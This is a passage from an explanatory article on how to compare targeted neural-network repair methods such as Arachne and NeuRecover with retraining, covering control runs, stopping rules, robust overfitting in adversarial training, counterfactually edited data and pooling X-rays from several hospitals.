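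Whichever stopping rule the team chooses, it has to apply that rule to both the fix and the control, using the same validation pictures. If only the fix gets a new validation set full of cats, the team will stop training it when it is best at cats, but won't do the same for the control. The result also depends on the measure. Khan and Misri's long runs looked harmless when judged by accuracy, but much worse when judged by how reliable the models' stated confidence was.

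Keeping the best of several models also biases the comparison. If ten runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will on average score about 3 points above the mean. A team that tries a fix ten times and compares the best result with a single control will on average find an improvement of about 3 points, even if the new pictures are useless. Long runs have a similar advantage when the team keeps the best epoch, because they offer more epochs to choose from. Li, Yumer and Ramanan reported their CIFAR-10 results from the best epoch, so some of the small gain from longer training may come from that choice.

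Choosing on the test set is worse, because no untouched pictures then remain to expose the mistake. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that runs of standard networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary substantially in their test scores but very little in how well they would do on the whole population from which the test pictures come. The run with the best test score mostly had a lucky match with those particular pictures, so its lead would largely disappear in use. A bigger test set reduces that kind of luck without any further training. Jordan's finding may not apply to unstable cases such as Zhou and colleagues' sentence task, where some models seem to be much worse than others.

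### What to do with three or four runs

Few teams will train a hundred models to explain one fix. If the fix continues training from the deployed weights, the most useful second run is a control that continues from the same weights on the old data alone, with the same number of updates, learning-rate schedule and stopping rule. In the cat example, the fix would score about 78% and the control about 66%. The deployed model's 60% can't replace the control score, because that model has had neither the added data nor the extra training.

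The third run should repeat the control with a different seed. If the two controls score 65% and 67%, a score of 78% for the fix is convincing, but if they score 58% and 74%, the measurements are too noisy to support a conclusion. A fourth run should repeat the fix. With two runs of each and a standard deviation of 2 points, a difference of more than 3.3 points would be hard to attribute to chance, and the difference in the example is well above that, at 12 points.

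If pictures of hard-to-find cats cost much more than ordinary pictures, the team might prefer to use the fourth run to test the old data plus the same number of ordinary pictures, with the same extra training. But a single run can reveal only a large difference. The 3-point advantage of cats over ordinary pictures in the example would be too small to distinguish from noise, so the team shouldn't conclude from a similar score that ordinary pictures are just as good.

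For every run, the team should record the repair rate and break rate relative to the deployed model, using pictures that none of the models trained on. The control, which continues training on the old data, provides the baseline for the repair rate. If the fix corrects 35% of the deployed model's failures and the control corrects 25%, the new pictures can account for only the other 10 percentage points.

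## Experiments that set retraining against targeted repair

Researchers who build targeted repair methods often test them against retraining, and some count the errors that retraining fixes and the new ones it introduces. These counts depend heavily on which procedure the researchers call retraining. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) compared its method, Arachne, with continued training on a few old pictures. Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with training from scratch on a larger dataset. Neither comparison included a control run on the old data alone.

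In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) call retraining a typical way to fix a network that treats people differently because of attributes such as gender or age. They object that it takes a lot of resources and needs the original training set, which a team may lack if it got the model from another company or if the data are private. Arachne, by contrast, needs only the failures and a couple of hundred pictures that the model gets right.

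### How Arachne edits weights

Arachne changes a handful of weights and leaves the rest alone. It considers only the weights that lead into the network's last layer, because a change nearer the input would affect more of the calculation. To correct a classifier that mistakes cats for dogs, it works as follows:

1. It takes a few of the failures and 200 pictures that the classifier gets right.
2. For each weight in the last layer, it calculates how strongly a small change would affect the loss on the failures. It keeps the weights with the strongest effect, 20 for each failure.
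3. For each of these weights, it multiplies the weight by the signal that passes through it when the network processes a failure. The result measures how much the weight contributes to the wrong answer.
4. It keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both measures. With five failures, about five weights usually remain.
5. It searches for new values for those weights and leaves all the others as they were.

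The search uses particle swarm optimisation. The program creates 100 candidate sets of values and scores each one. In every round, each candidate moves towards the best set it has found so far and towards the best set that any candidate has found, by partly random amounts. The search ends after 100 rounds, or after ten in a row without improvement. The score is

fitness = (failures fixed + 1) / (loss on failures + 1) + (successes kept + 1) / (loss on successes + 1).

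Because the score includes the losses, a repair can raise it by moving an answer in the right direction, even before the answer changes. If the loss is 1 on the failures and 0.1 on the successes, fixing another failure adds 1/2, or 0.5, to the score, while breaking a success subtracts 1/1.1, or 0.91. The search therefore tends to reject a repair that breaks even one of the 200 successes.

When given a single failure to fix, Arachne succeeded in 20% of runs on pictures of clothing, 37% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on traffic signs. No run succeeded when Sohn and colleagues chose the weights to edit at random, so the choice of weights matters.

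### Retraining on 205 old pictures

To compare Arachne with retraining, Sohn and colleagues needed networks with many failures, so they stopped training before the networks got 90% of their training pictures right. The CIFAR-10 network scored 85.0% on its training pictures and 70.0% on the test pictures. Arachne and the retraining run used the same 205 pictures, made up of five failures of one kind and 200 successes. Retraining lasted five epochs on the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign pictures and 20 on the clothing pictures.

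All 205 pictures were already in the training set, so this baseline adds no data. It tests extra passes over a small part of the old data, mixed in different proportions. On CIFAR-10, for example, the network mistook birds for deer in 517 training pictures, about 1% of the training set. Such pictures made up 2.4% of the 205, which included no other kind of failure.

For that fault, retraining fixed 75% of the five failures on average, and Arachne fixed 44%. Retraining broke about 1% of the 200 successes, and Arachne broke almost none. On one traffic-sign fault, however, retraining fixed 10% of the failures and Arachne fixed 52%.

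Retraining succeeded in 20% of its attempts on the bird fault, against 80% for Arachne. An attempt counts as a success only if it fixes at least one of the five misclassified pictures and causes no errors on the 200 that the model already classified correctly. A run that fixes all five but causes one new error therefore fails, while a run that fixes one and causes none succeeds. The success rate depends on both the quality of the repair and the number of pictures checked. If each of the 200 pictures had a 1% chance of becoming an error, independently of the others, a retraining run would avoid new errors only 13% of the time. With 1,000 pictures, it would almost never do so.

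Arachne's break rate looks better on those 200 pictures than elsewhere because its search used them to score candidate repairs. Sohn and colleagues also counted changes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures after repairs aimed at cats mistaken for dogs, and averaged the counts over repeated runs.

| On 10,000 test pictures | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed | 106 | 549 |
| Successes broken | 98 | 452 |
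| Net gain | 8 | 97 |
| Cats fixed | 90 | 200 |
| Dogs broken | 51 | 92 |
| Successes broken per 100 failures fixed | 92 | 82 |

Sohn and colleagues conclude that retraining is more disruptive than Arachne. In total, retraining did break more than four times as many correct classifications, across many categories. But it also fixed five times as many failures, so it broke slightly fewer correct classifications for each failure it fixed. On clothing pictures, retraining again broke more in total but fewer per fix, breaking 122 and fixing 141, while Arachne broke 89 and fixed 67. Arachne's advantage was that its repairs were more focused. On CIFAR-10, 85% of them were cats, compared with 36% for retraining.

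Retraining raised accuracy in every case, as expected for networks whose training had stopped early. More passes over any of the old pictures might have done the same. The researchers would have needed a run on 205 randomly chosen training pictures to find out whether the five failures mattered. They also stopped retraining when accuracy on the test set began to drop, so they used the same test set to help choose the model and to measure its accuracy. They acknowledge that the baseline is too simplistic, and explain that they wanted one that, like Arachne, needed no additional data. They see Arachne as a stopgap until a team can retrain properly.

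In another experiment, closer to the situation of a deployed model, the researchers fully trained a CIFAR-10 network, took 20 failures from half of the test set, and had Arachne repair them one after another. Arachne fixed 15, but over those repairs accuracy on the other half of the test set fell from 72.3% to 70.0%. That is a net loss of about 115 correctly classified pictures out of 5,000, or nearly eight for every failure fixed. The experiment did not include a retraining run for comparison.

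### NeuRecover and its baseline

Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover to spoil fewer correct answers than Arachne. They reasoned that a network can more easily recover a correct answer if it gave that answer earlier in training, so NeuRecover compares the finished network with a copy saved one epoch before the end. It looks for weights that changed a lot during that last epoch and strongly affect the pictures the network started getting wrong. It then drops any that also strongly affect the pictures the network started getting right. It can choose weights from several layers near the output.

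The search for new values is like Arachne's, with two changes. The score uses shares of the failures and successes instead of counts, because Tokui and colleagues found Arachne's score too sensitive to the number of pictures in each group. The search also tries to protect only the successes that the network came closest to getting wrong. For an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, Arachne's score led to a break rate of 19.9% and a loss of 10.3 points of accuracy, compared with 5.0% and 2.1 points for the new score.

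Tokui and colleagues set up their retraining baseline in almost the opposite way to Sohn and colleagues. They returned the networks to their initial state and trained them for the same ten epochs as before, adding the failures from the repair set and a sample of its successes to the training data. They did this because the original networks were still under-trained, and they kept the number of epochs the same so that the added images would be the only difference.

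It removes the largest confound, but three others remain. One is the larger number of updates. The 8-layer network got about a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, so the repair set of 10,000 would have added about 2,500 failures to the 40,000 training pictures, or at least 6% more updates before counting the sampled successes. Also, no run added the same number of randomly chosen new pictures instead, so the results don't show whether choosing failures helped. Finally, no run repeated the original training to measure how much results vary by chance.

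Tokui and colleagues averaged their results over four ways of splitting the data. Averaging reduces the effect of chance on accuracy, since lucky runs offset unlucky ones. It doesn't reduce the effect on repair and break rates, because whenever the two networks disagree by chance and one is right, the result counts as either a repair or a break.

### Repairs without new pictures

The same experiments provide a rough substitute for the missing control. To build NeuRecover, Tokui and colleagues recorded how many test images switched between correct and incorrect classification during the tenth epoch of the original training, when the data stayed the same. The table compares those counts with the effect of retraining on added data, calculated from the published rates.

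| Dataset and network | Retraining: fixed | Retraining: broken | Tenth epoch: fixed | Tenth epoch: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8 layers | 217 | 130 | 167 | 194 |
| Traffic signs, 16 layers | 388 | 226 | 344 | 319 |
| Traffic signs, 19 layers | 716 | 482 | 441 | 399 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 970 | 825 | 907 | 734 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 692 | 409 | 477 | 488 |
| CIFAR-10, 19 layers | 581 | 377 | 351 | 326 |
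| Clothing, 8 layers | 333 | 283 | 251 | 257 |
| Clothing, 16 layers | 274 | 180 | 171 | 153 |
| Clothing, 19 layers | 318 | 186 | 195 | 180 |

For the 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, retraining on added data corrected the classification of about 970 of the 10,000 test pictures and introduced errors on about 825. In the original run, one more epoch on unchanged data had corrected 907 and introduced errors on 734. The extra epoch had therefore corrected nearly as many pictures, but a team that saw only the 970 corrections would probably credit the added data.

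Tokui and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is imperfect. The tenth epoch continued from the ninth, so its results include any benefit of longer training, whereas the retrained network started from scratch and trained for no more epochs than the original. The results of two separate runs would probably also differ more than those of two neighbouring epochs in one run.

The right control would have been a second ten-epoch run on the original pictures. On average, such a run corrects as many misclassified pictures as it newly misclassifies, because neither network has an advantage over the other. The net gain, meaning repairs minus new errors, is therefore a better guide to the value of the added data than the number of repairs. For the 8-layer network on CIFAR-10, the net gain was 145 pictures, only 15% of the repairs. For the 16-layer network, it was 282, or 41%.

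By this measure, the added data probably helped. Retraining had a positive net gain in all nine cases, and the gain was larger than that from the tenth epoch in all but the 8-layer CIFAR-10 network. Some of the benefit may have come from the additional updates, but 6% more updates seem too few to explain a gain of nearly three percentage points on the 16-layer network.

NeuRecover did worse than retraining on overall accuracy. It raised accuracy in two of the nine cases, and on CIFAR-10 with 8 layers it fixed about 150 images and broke about 370. Its break rate was lower than retraining's in six cases and higher in the other three, although Tokui and colleagues say that NeuRecover keeps break rates lower than retraining does.

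### Retraining on one kind of failure

Tokui and colleagues suspected that retraining does well on overall accuracy because it can fix whichever failures are easiest. They therefore ran a second comparison aimed at one kind of failure in each dataset, cats mistaken for dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts mistaken for T-shirts in the clothing pictures. This is closer to what the practitioners at their workshop had asked for.

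The table below gives the share of target pictures (misclassified cats or shirts) that were fixed, and the share of all pictures originally classified correctly that were broken. The fifth column gives the repair rate over every kind of failure, calculated from the published break rate and change in accuracy.

| Dataset and network | NeuRecover: target fixed | NeuRecover: broken | Retraining: target fixed | Retraining: all failures fixed | Retraining: broken |
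|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 12.4% | 1.8% | 35.9% | 35% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 4.6% | 0.5% | 17.3% | 27% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 19 layers | 5.9% | 2.0% | 9.4% | 12% | 8.5% |
| Clothing, 8 layers | 8.2% | 0.5% | 22.5% | 30% | 3.1% |
| Clothing, 16 layers | 2.0% | 0.3% | 15.3% | 25% | 2.8% |
| Clothing, 19 layers | 2.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 13% | 2.3% |

NeuRecover broke between a tenth and a quarter as many previously correct classifications as retraining did, but it fixed far fewer of the target pictures, as few as 2% of them. The researchers had to write their own version of Arachne because its code was not public. Their version fixed more target pictures than retraining in four of the six cases, but it lowered overall accuracy in all six, by up to 9.2 points, largely because the repaired models labelled dogs as cats and T-shirts as shirts.

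Retraining hardly seems to have been targeted. In five of the six cases it fixed a smaller share of the target pictures than of failures in general, and in the sixth the shares were about equal. That may be because cats and dogs are hard to tell apart, so the new pictures may still have helped. But if a team added cat pictures and 36% of its cat failures disappeared, that would not prove the new pictures had helped, since 35% of all other failures disappeared too.

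These runs also approximate the missing chance-only control, because they added so little data. The 8-layer CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 450 cats in the test set, and the equally large repair set presumably held a similar number. Not counting the sampled successes, adding these failures would have enlarged the training set by about 1%. Even so, retraining fixed 35% of all failures and broke 12.7% of successes. When Tokui and colleagues added every kind of failure, retraining fixed 38% and broke 11.1%. Across the six cases, the repair rate with the narrow addition was 67% to 93% of the rate with the broad one, while average accuracy barely changed.

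Tokui and colleagues use the term "shuffling effect" for the many repairs and many regressions that retraining produces at once, even within the same category. They point out that this creates a lot of work when engineers have to examine every failure for safety, since each new failure needs another check even if accuracy has risen.

### Sixteen methods under one set-up

Sohn and colleagues and Tokui and colleagues each tested their own method. A study by You and colleagues tested 16 published methods on five image datasets, three times each. The researchers used separate data for repair, validation and testing, and grouped the methods by the part of the network they change. Six retrain or adjust the whole model, two change particular layers, and eight, including Arachne and NeuRecover, change weights at chosen neurons, the small units that make up a layer.

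| What the method changes | Average change in accuracy | Average repair rate | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +0.17% | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 6.0% | 0.94% |
| Neurons | −1.01% | 7.3% | 1.72% |

The changes in accuracy are relative to the original model's accuracy, so they are not percentage points. The repair rate and the negative flip rate, in the two right-hand columns, seem to have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. The printed formula for the repair rate divides the number of repairs by all test inputs, but You and colleagues must have divided by the number of failures. Their network for handwritten digits was already right 97.9% of the time, so dividing by all inputs could not give a rate above 2.1%, yet they report more than 70% for one method. The negative flip rate seems to use all inputs, as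 in its formula.

Whole-model methods come out best on accuracy and repairs, but the average may overstate their accuracy. You et al. marked a result as corrupted, and gave no figures for it, when a method reduced a network's accuracy by more than 10%. This happened five times, always with a method that changes the whole model. If the average leaves those five out, counting each as a loss of just 10% would turn the gain of 0.17% into a loss of about 1.5%, the worst of the three.

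The 16 methods don't include a control that simply continues training on the old data. FSGMix, a whole-model method, trains further on altered copies of the training pictures. HUDD groups the failures, looks for similar pictures in the repair set and retrains on those. Both combine extra training with a way of choosing or making examples, and without the control nobody can tell how much the choice of examples contributed. HUDD had the best result on one variant of CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy by about 5%. The original network was right only 65.5% of the time, so it might have improved from further training alone.

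Apricot shows that large repairs are possible without new examples. It trains 20 more networks on parts of the original training set and uses them to decide how to adjust the faulty network's weights. On handwritten digits, it fixed over 70% of the failures and raised accuracy from 97.9% to about 99%. The original network may not have reached its limit, so longer training might have achieved much of this more simply. On the CIFAR-10 variant, Apricot fixed only 2.6% of failures, and on ImageNet it ruined the network.

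The methods also differed in the data they used. Apricot, Arachne and four others used only the training set and the model, while HUDD, FSGMix and several more used the repair set. Computation varied even more. On CIFAR-10, Apricot took 227 hours, Arachne 19 minutes and one of the layer methods 49 seconds. The averages can help a team choose a tool, but because neither data nor computation was matched, they don't show that changing the whole model is better in principle than editing a few weights.

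Retraining and targeted repair also overlap. I-REPAIR, one of the neuron methods, selects weights that affect the failures more than the successes, then trains only those weights in the usual way. It fixed more failures than most of the other neuron methods, but accuracy fell sharply on four datasets. Ma and colleagues' fairness method also starts with ordinary training steps, then solves for new weights in the last layer.

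Most methods could not repair many failures without causing damage elsewhere. Of 63 usable combinations of method and dataset, only 11 fixed more than 5% of the failures without lowering accuracy, and ten of those used whole-model methods. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, fixed nothing on four of the datasets and so caused no regressions there.

You and colleagues also measured side effects that accuracy doesn't capture. HUDD made every network easier to fool with tiny input changes designed to cause errors. One of the layer methods increased a face classifier's unequal treatment of racial groups by 44%. INNER, a neuron method, reduced that inequality by 34%, but on handwritten digits it raised the success rate of attacks from about 81% to 99.7%. No method was in the best group on every measure. Combining the answers of the original and repaired networks reduced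 these side effects in a small trial, but it requires running both networks.

### Fujitsu's car images

A company may want a repair that causes no regressions. Nakagawa and colleagues tried to achieve this at Fujitsu with a simplified NeuRecover, on a network that sorts car images into seven categories. They aimed one repair at partly hidden cars and another at cars pictured from the front or back. A third experiment imitated conditions that change after a model goes into service by making front and back views rare in the training data but common in the repair data.

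For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but the repaired model got some images wrong that the original had got right. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that this target was harder because objects can hide a car in so many ways. For front and back views, the repairs avoided regressions in the repaired category but improved accuracy only slightly, and even less after the simulated change in conditions. In some runs, the safest solution left the weights almost unchanged.

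When the researchers doubled the number of successes that the search for settings tried to protect, from 500 to 1,000, the number of regressions unexpectedly rose. Their score used the share of successes that survived, so with twice as many pictures, each regression lowered it half as much.

Even the modest results are somewhat optimistic, because Nakagawa and colleagues highlight the settings with the fewest regressions on the test data. Some of those settings may have suited the test images and would do less well on new ones. The study also didn't test retraining, so it doesn't show whether retraining would have broken more of Fujitsu's correct answers, or how many more failures it would have fixed.

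Nakagawa and colleagues also noticed that the search favours failures that are easy to fix, since it gives every repair equal weight. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues studied which failures these are in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*. They applied Arachne to the three most common faults in each of three image classifiers and compared the images whose results changed with those whose results didn't. Failures were hard to repair when the network had high confidence in its wrong answer, and correct classifications tended to break when its confidence had been low.

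Four simple measures of the network's confidence and error predicted the damage quite well. Given one correct answer that Arachne broke and one that it left correct, the predictors ranked the broken one as more at risk 93% of the time on average. The figure was 77% for predicting which mistakes it would fix. This suggests that Arachne mostly changes answers that were already close to the border between two categories. Those are presumably also the answers most likely to change when a team retrains on the same data, so a high repair rate may be weak evidence that a method fixes the confident mistakes that worry users most.

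### Comparisons from 2026

Recent work has improved the repair methods more than it has improved the comparison with retraining. Ishimoto and colleagues tested RepTran on 18 faults in a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. RepTran's average repair rate was 74.7%, compared with 17.1% for Arachne, and it took about eight minutes per repair rather than ten. But each fault had only 8 to 42 test pictures, so a single picture could shift a fault's repair rate by 2 to 12 percentage points. The study did not include full retraining as a baseline.

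A study from November 2026 has much better controls. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, gave faulty vision models to an agent, a program built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 that could inspect a network, run it a limited number of times and edit its weights. The researchers had created the faults themselves, for example by reversing the colour channels of the pictures or flipping some of the network's internal filters. They therefore knew how well each model had worked before, and could measure

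recovery = (score after repair − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score).

If a fault lowers a score from 80% to 50% and a repair raises it to 74%, the repair has recovered 24 of the 30 lost percentage points. This is a recovery of 0.8, the lowest value that counted as repaired.

The researchers also included 21 models with no fault to check how much harm a method does when there is nothing to fix, which the earlier comparisons could not measure. The agent left all 21 unchanged. It repaired 123 of the 162 faulty models, and none of its edits lowered a score by more than 0.03 points. The main alternatives, chosen in advance, included a library of repair scripts and continued training on 200 or 500 labelled pictures. Continued training recovered little of the lost performance on most of these faults and often lowered scores, even for models with no fault.

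Retraining did poorly here, but it could hardly have won this test. The models had learned their task properly and failed because someone had, in effect, connected them wrongly. Reordering a few weights almost exactly undoes a reversed colour channel, while retraining on a few hundred labelled pictures is a clumsy way to do it. We can infer little from this result about a model that fails because it has never seen a hairless cat. The experiment does show the risk of retraining before finding the cause, since the agent repaired the model in 115 of 124 runs after a correct diagnosis and in none of 13 after a wrong one.

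Li and colleagues also tested their own agent against an ordinary script, which they wrote after the main rounds using what they had learned about the faults. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models, and the agent repaired 33. The agent was clearly better only on five types of fault that the script did not cover, where it repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. Much of the agent's apparent skill at editing weights was therefore knowledge of the faults.

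Faults that come from training itself seem harder to remove by editing the weights. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes an image classifier that distinguishes 12 breeds. The researchers damaged it by training its last two layers further on false labels. They picked two sets of four similar breeds and gave every photograph in a set the label of one breed in that set. After eight rounds of this training and an attempt to repair the weights, the network's accuracy on the six mislabelled breeds was still on average 29.9 percentage points below that of the healthy network. Its accuracy on the two breeds whose labels had been used for the others was 8.0 points higher, so the repaired network apparently still gave those two labels too often. The obvious remedy for a fault like this is to correct the labels and train again. Comparing the result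 with an equally long run on the false labels would show how much the corrected labels contributed.

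## Experiments that change only the data or only the length of training

Most comparisons between retraining and targeted repair change the data and the amount of training together. Researchers working on other problems have varied one while holding the other fixed, or nearly so. They found that either change can make a model worse, so harm from one can cancel a benefit from the other.

### Longer training on the same pictures

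An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by training the network on attacked pictures. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It makes a small random change to every picture.
2. It works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and moves the pixel a small step that way.
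3. If a pixel is now further from its original value than a set limit allows, it moves the pixel back to the limit. A common limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, often ten times in all, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked pictures.

In symbols, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

sum over all pictures of max over δ of loss(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*),

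where *x* is a picture, *y* its label and δ any change within the limit.

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) kept the training data fixed and measured robust error throughout training. Robust error is the share of test images that a network gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, it fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

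| Dataset | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (limit of 4 instead of 8) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The decline began after a cut in the learning rate, but smoother schedules didn't prevent it. They only made the decline smoother, and their best epochs were worse. Larger networks had lower robust error, but their performance still declined.

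For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a model that other researchers had released. This is very close to the old-data control run described earlier, and it made the model far worse. Suppose a team had trained the same model for just as long, but with added pictures that by themselves would reduce robust error by 10 points. If the two effects add, robust error would still have risen by about 13 points, and the team would probably have blamed the new pictures.

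Researchers comparing training methods had already drawn wrong conclusions because of extra epochs. TRADES, a more elaborate form of adversarial training, had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial improvement on the basic method. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at its best epoch to 50.6%. The basic method, tested with the same network design and attack, reached 42.3% at its best epoch. They conclude that early stopping alone can match nearly all the gains credited to newer methods.

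They chose those best epochs using the test set, which usually makes a result look better than it is. The bias seems small here. When they trained a smaller network and chose the epoch using 1,000 pictures held out from training, the robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the epoch that did best on the test set.

The same mistake can make useless data look valuable. A team might have a deployed model that was trained to the end and has a robust error of 51.4%. If the team added pictures that make no difference, retrained from scratch and kept the best epoch this time, robust error would fall to about 43%, and the team would wrongly credit the new pictures.

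Stopping one run early and not the other can also hide a real benefit. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to the training data for the smaller network. The lowest robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, but the average over the last five epochs was 47.1%, no better than early stopping on the old data. Comparing that average with the early-stopping result would suggest that the added pictures didn't help. Comparing the ends of both runs would suggest a benefit, because on the old data the network ended at 53% or more even with well-tuned penalties on its weights. Rice and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 40.2% and 47.1% to large swings from one epoch to the next, not to steady overfitting. With 10,000 test pictures, swings of several points are too large to be luck, so some epochs did produce better networks, and the researchers could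 have used a validation set to find one.

### Robust training in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training is still the main defence. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) calls it the most reliable one known, though it takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. A version with a single attack step takes less computation but can fail much more suddenly. In one run, the network's accuracy on validation pictures under a stronger attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch. The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, so the training loss did not reveal the failure.

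Robust overfitting also persists. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that a newer optimiser speeds up the early epochs but doesn't prevent the later decline in robustness, and recommends early stopping based on attacked validation images. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the decline is severe when the attack limit is large and slight when the limit is 2 out of 255. The decline can be avoided even at larger limits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a reformulated method whose last epoch is about as robust as its best.

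A team that measures only ordinary accuracy could miss a network's loss of robustness to attack during training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test pictures that a network had classified correctly under attack at its best epoch but not at its last. At the last epoch, the network still classified most of them correctly without an attack.

More data seems to improve robustness, up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments on CIFAR-10 in which robustness rose with network and dataset size, then levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. RobustBench, the leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on, records whether each model used data beyond the standard training set, so readers can avoid crediting a method with a gain that may have come from extra images.

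In ordinary training, longer runs help more often than not. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) trained each model with 100 random seeds and found that performance generally improved with more epochs. But of its four forecasting models, one had its lowest average error after one epoch, another after four, and a third after nine. The learning rate can affect whether longer training helps or hurts. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), language models held steady or improved over 16 epochs when the learning rate fell during training, but got worse with a high constant rate, even on the kind of mathematics they were training on.

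### Edited examples against ordinary ones

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on specially edited examples with training on the same number of ordinary ones. The task was language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is asleep on a train" implies "A woman is resting" and contradicts "A woman is awake".

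Models can do well on a standard dataset for this task, SNLI, without learning to compare the sentences. Words such as "no" and "never" appear often in its contradictions, and some models given only the second sentence have scored as much as 35 points above chance. Researchers had tried to break such patterns by paying people to change an example just enough to change its label. They hoped models trained on both versions would learn which differences matter.

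Huang and colleagues trained a language model on three sets:

| Training set | Examples | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 1,700 | 21,500 |
| The same originals plus edited versions | 8,300 | 42,500 |
| Ordinary SNLI examples | 8,300 | 60,200 |

The researchers drew five different ordinary samples and trained 20 models in each round, with random seeds and settings. They then tested the models on sentences from other kinds of text. The models trained on originals plus edited versions did better than those trained on the originals alone, but no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On this test, more examples helped and editing added nothing. Without the control, the improvement would have looked like an effect of editing.

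Models trained on either of the two larger sets could also train equally long, for up to 20 epochs under the same early-stopping rule. Models trained on only 1,700 examples could make about a fifth as many updates at the same batch size, so their lower scores may partly reflect shorter training.

Huang and colleagues compare equal numbers of edited and new examples, which is fair if, as they assume, editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If editing took half as long, the same money would buy twice as many edited examples, and the result might be different.

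The added examples hurt performance on one test, which attached the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair without changing the correct answer. Models trained with edited examples did worse than both those trained on ordinary examples and those trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negative words and contradiction. This is plausible because adding "not" is an easy way to reverse a sentence's meaning, but they did not test it.

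Later work in favour of edited examples mostly proposes better ways to make or use them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) argues for going beyond minimal edits and uses a program to produce freer rewrites. These gave better results than minimal edits for judging whether text from a new source was positive or negative, provided that they stayed fairly close to the originals. This fits the table above, in which the edited set has about 30% fewer distinct four-word sequences than the ordinary one. The finding doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the task is different and the main comparison is between two kinds of edit. *PairCFR* (2024) also changes the training method, using contrastive learning on pairs of original and edited examples, so any gain can't be credited to the data alone. Huang and colleagues still see a use for edited examples in test sets, where they can expose weaknesses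 that ordinary examples miss.

### X-rays from a second hospital

Another hospital is an obvious place to get more data for a program that reads chest X-rays. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding such data, using four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 X-rays each. They trained a network to detect one condition at a time, using either one collection or that collection plus a second. They made 108 such comparisons, with three runs of each model, and kept the network, batch size, learning rate and stopping rule the same.

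They tested every model on patients from both hospitals and calculated its accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each. The lowest of these four figures is the worst-group accuracy. It fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%) when they added X-rays from the second hospital to the training data, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

The likely reason is that the model learned to recognise the hospital. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in the MIMIC collection but only 1.3% of those in the NIH collection. Within either collection, knowing the hospital doesn't help identify who is ill. In the combined data, however, an X-ray from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show pneumonia as one from NIH. A network can therefore reduce its loss by detecting traces of the scanner or of the hospital's image processing, and raising its estimate of the risk for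 MIMIC patients. This shortcut works for ill patients at MIMIC and healthy patients at NIH, but the program may miss pneumonia in ill patients at NIH.

Networks can easily identify which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this separated two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels from the middle of the image. Networks trained only to detect disease also contained enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in their training data.

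This does not prove that they used the information, so Compton and colleagues checked for which patients accuracy rose and for which it fell. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, it rose for the patients on whom the shortcut works and fell for the others. That is good evidence that the networks used the shortcut, although a simpler effect may have contributed. The harm tended to be greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection, and adding many healthy X-rays could make a network answer "healthy" more often for patients from every hospital, even if it could not tell the hospitals apart.

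Adding a second collection of X-rays also makes the training set larger, so Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison after randomly cutting the combined set to the size of the original. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of cases, compared with 43% at full size. The larger number of X-rays had therefore offset some of the harm from mixing hospitals.

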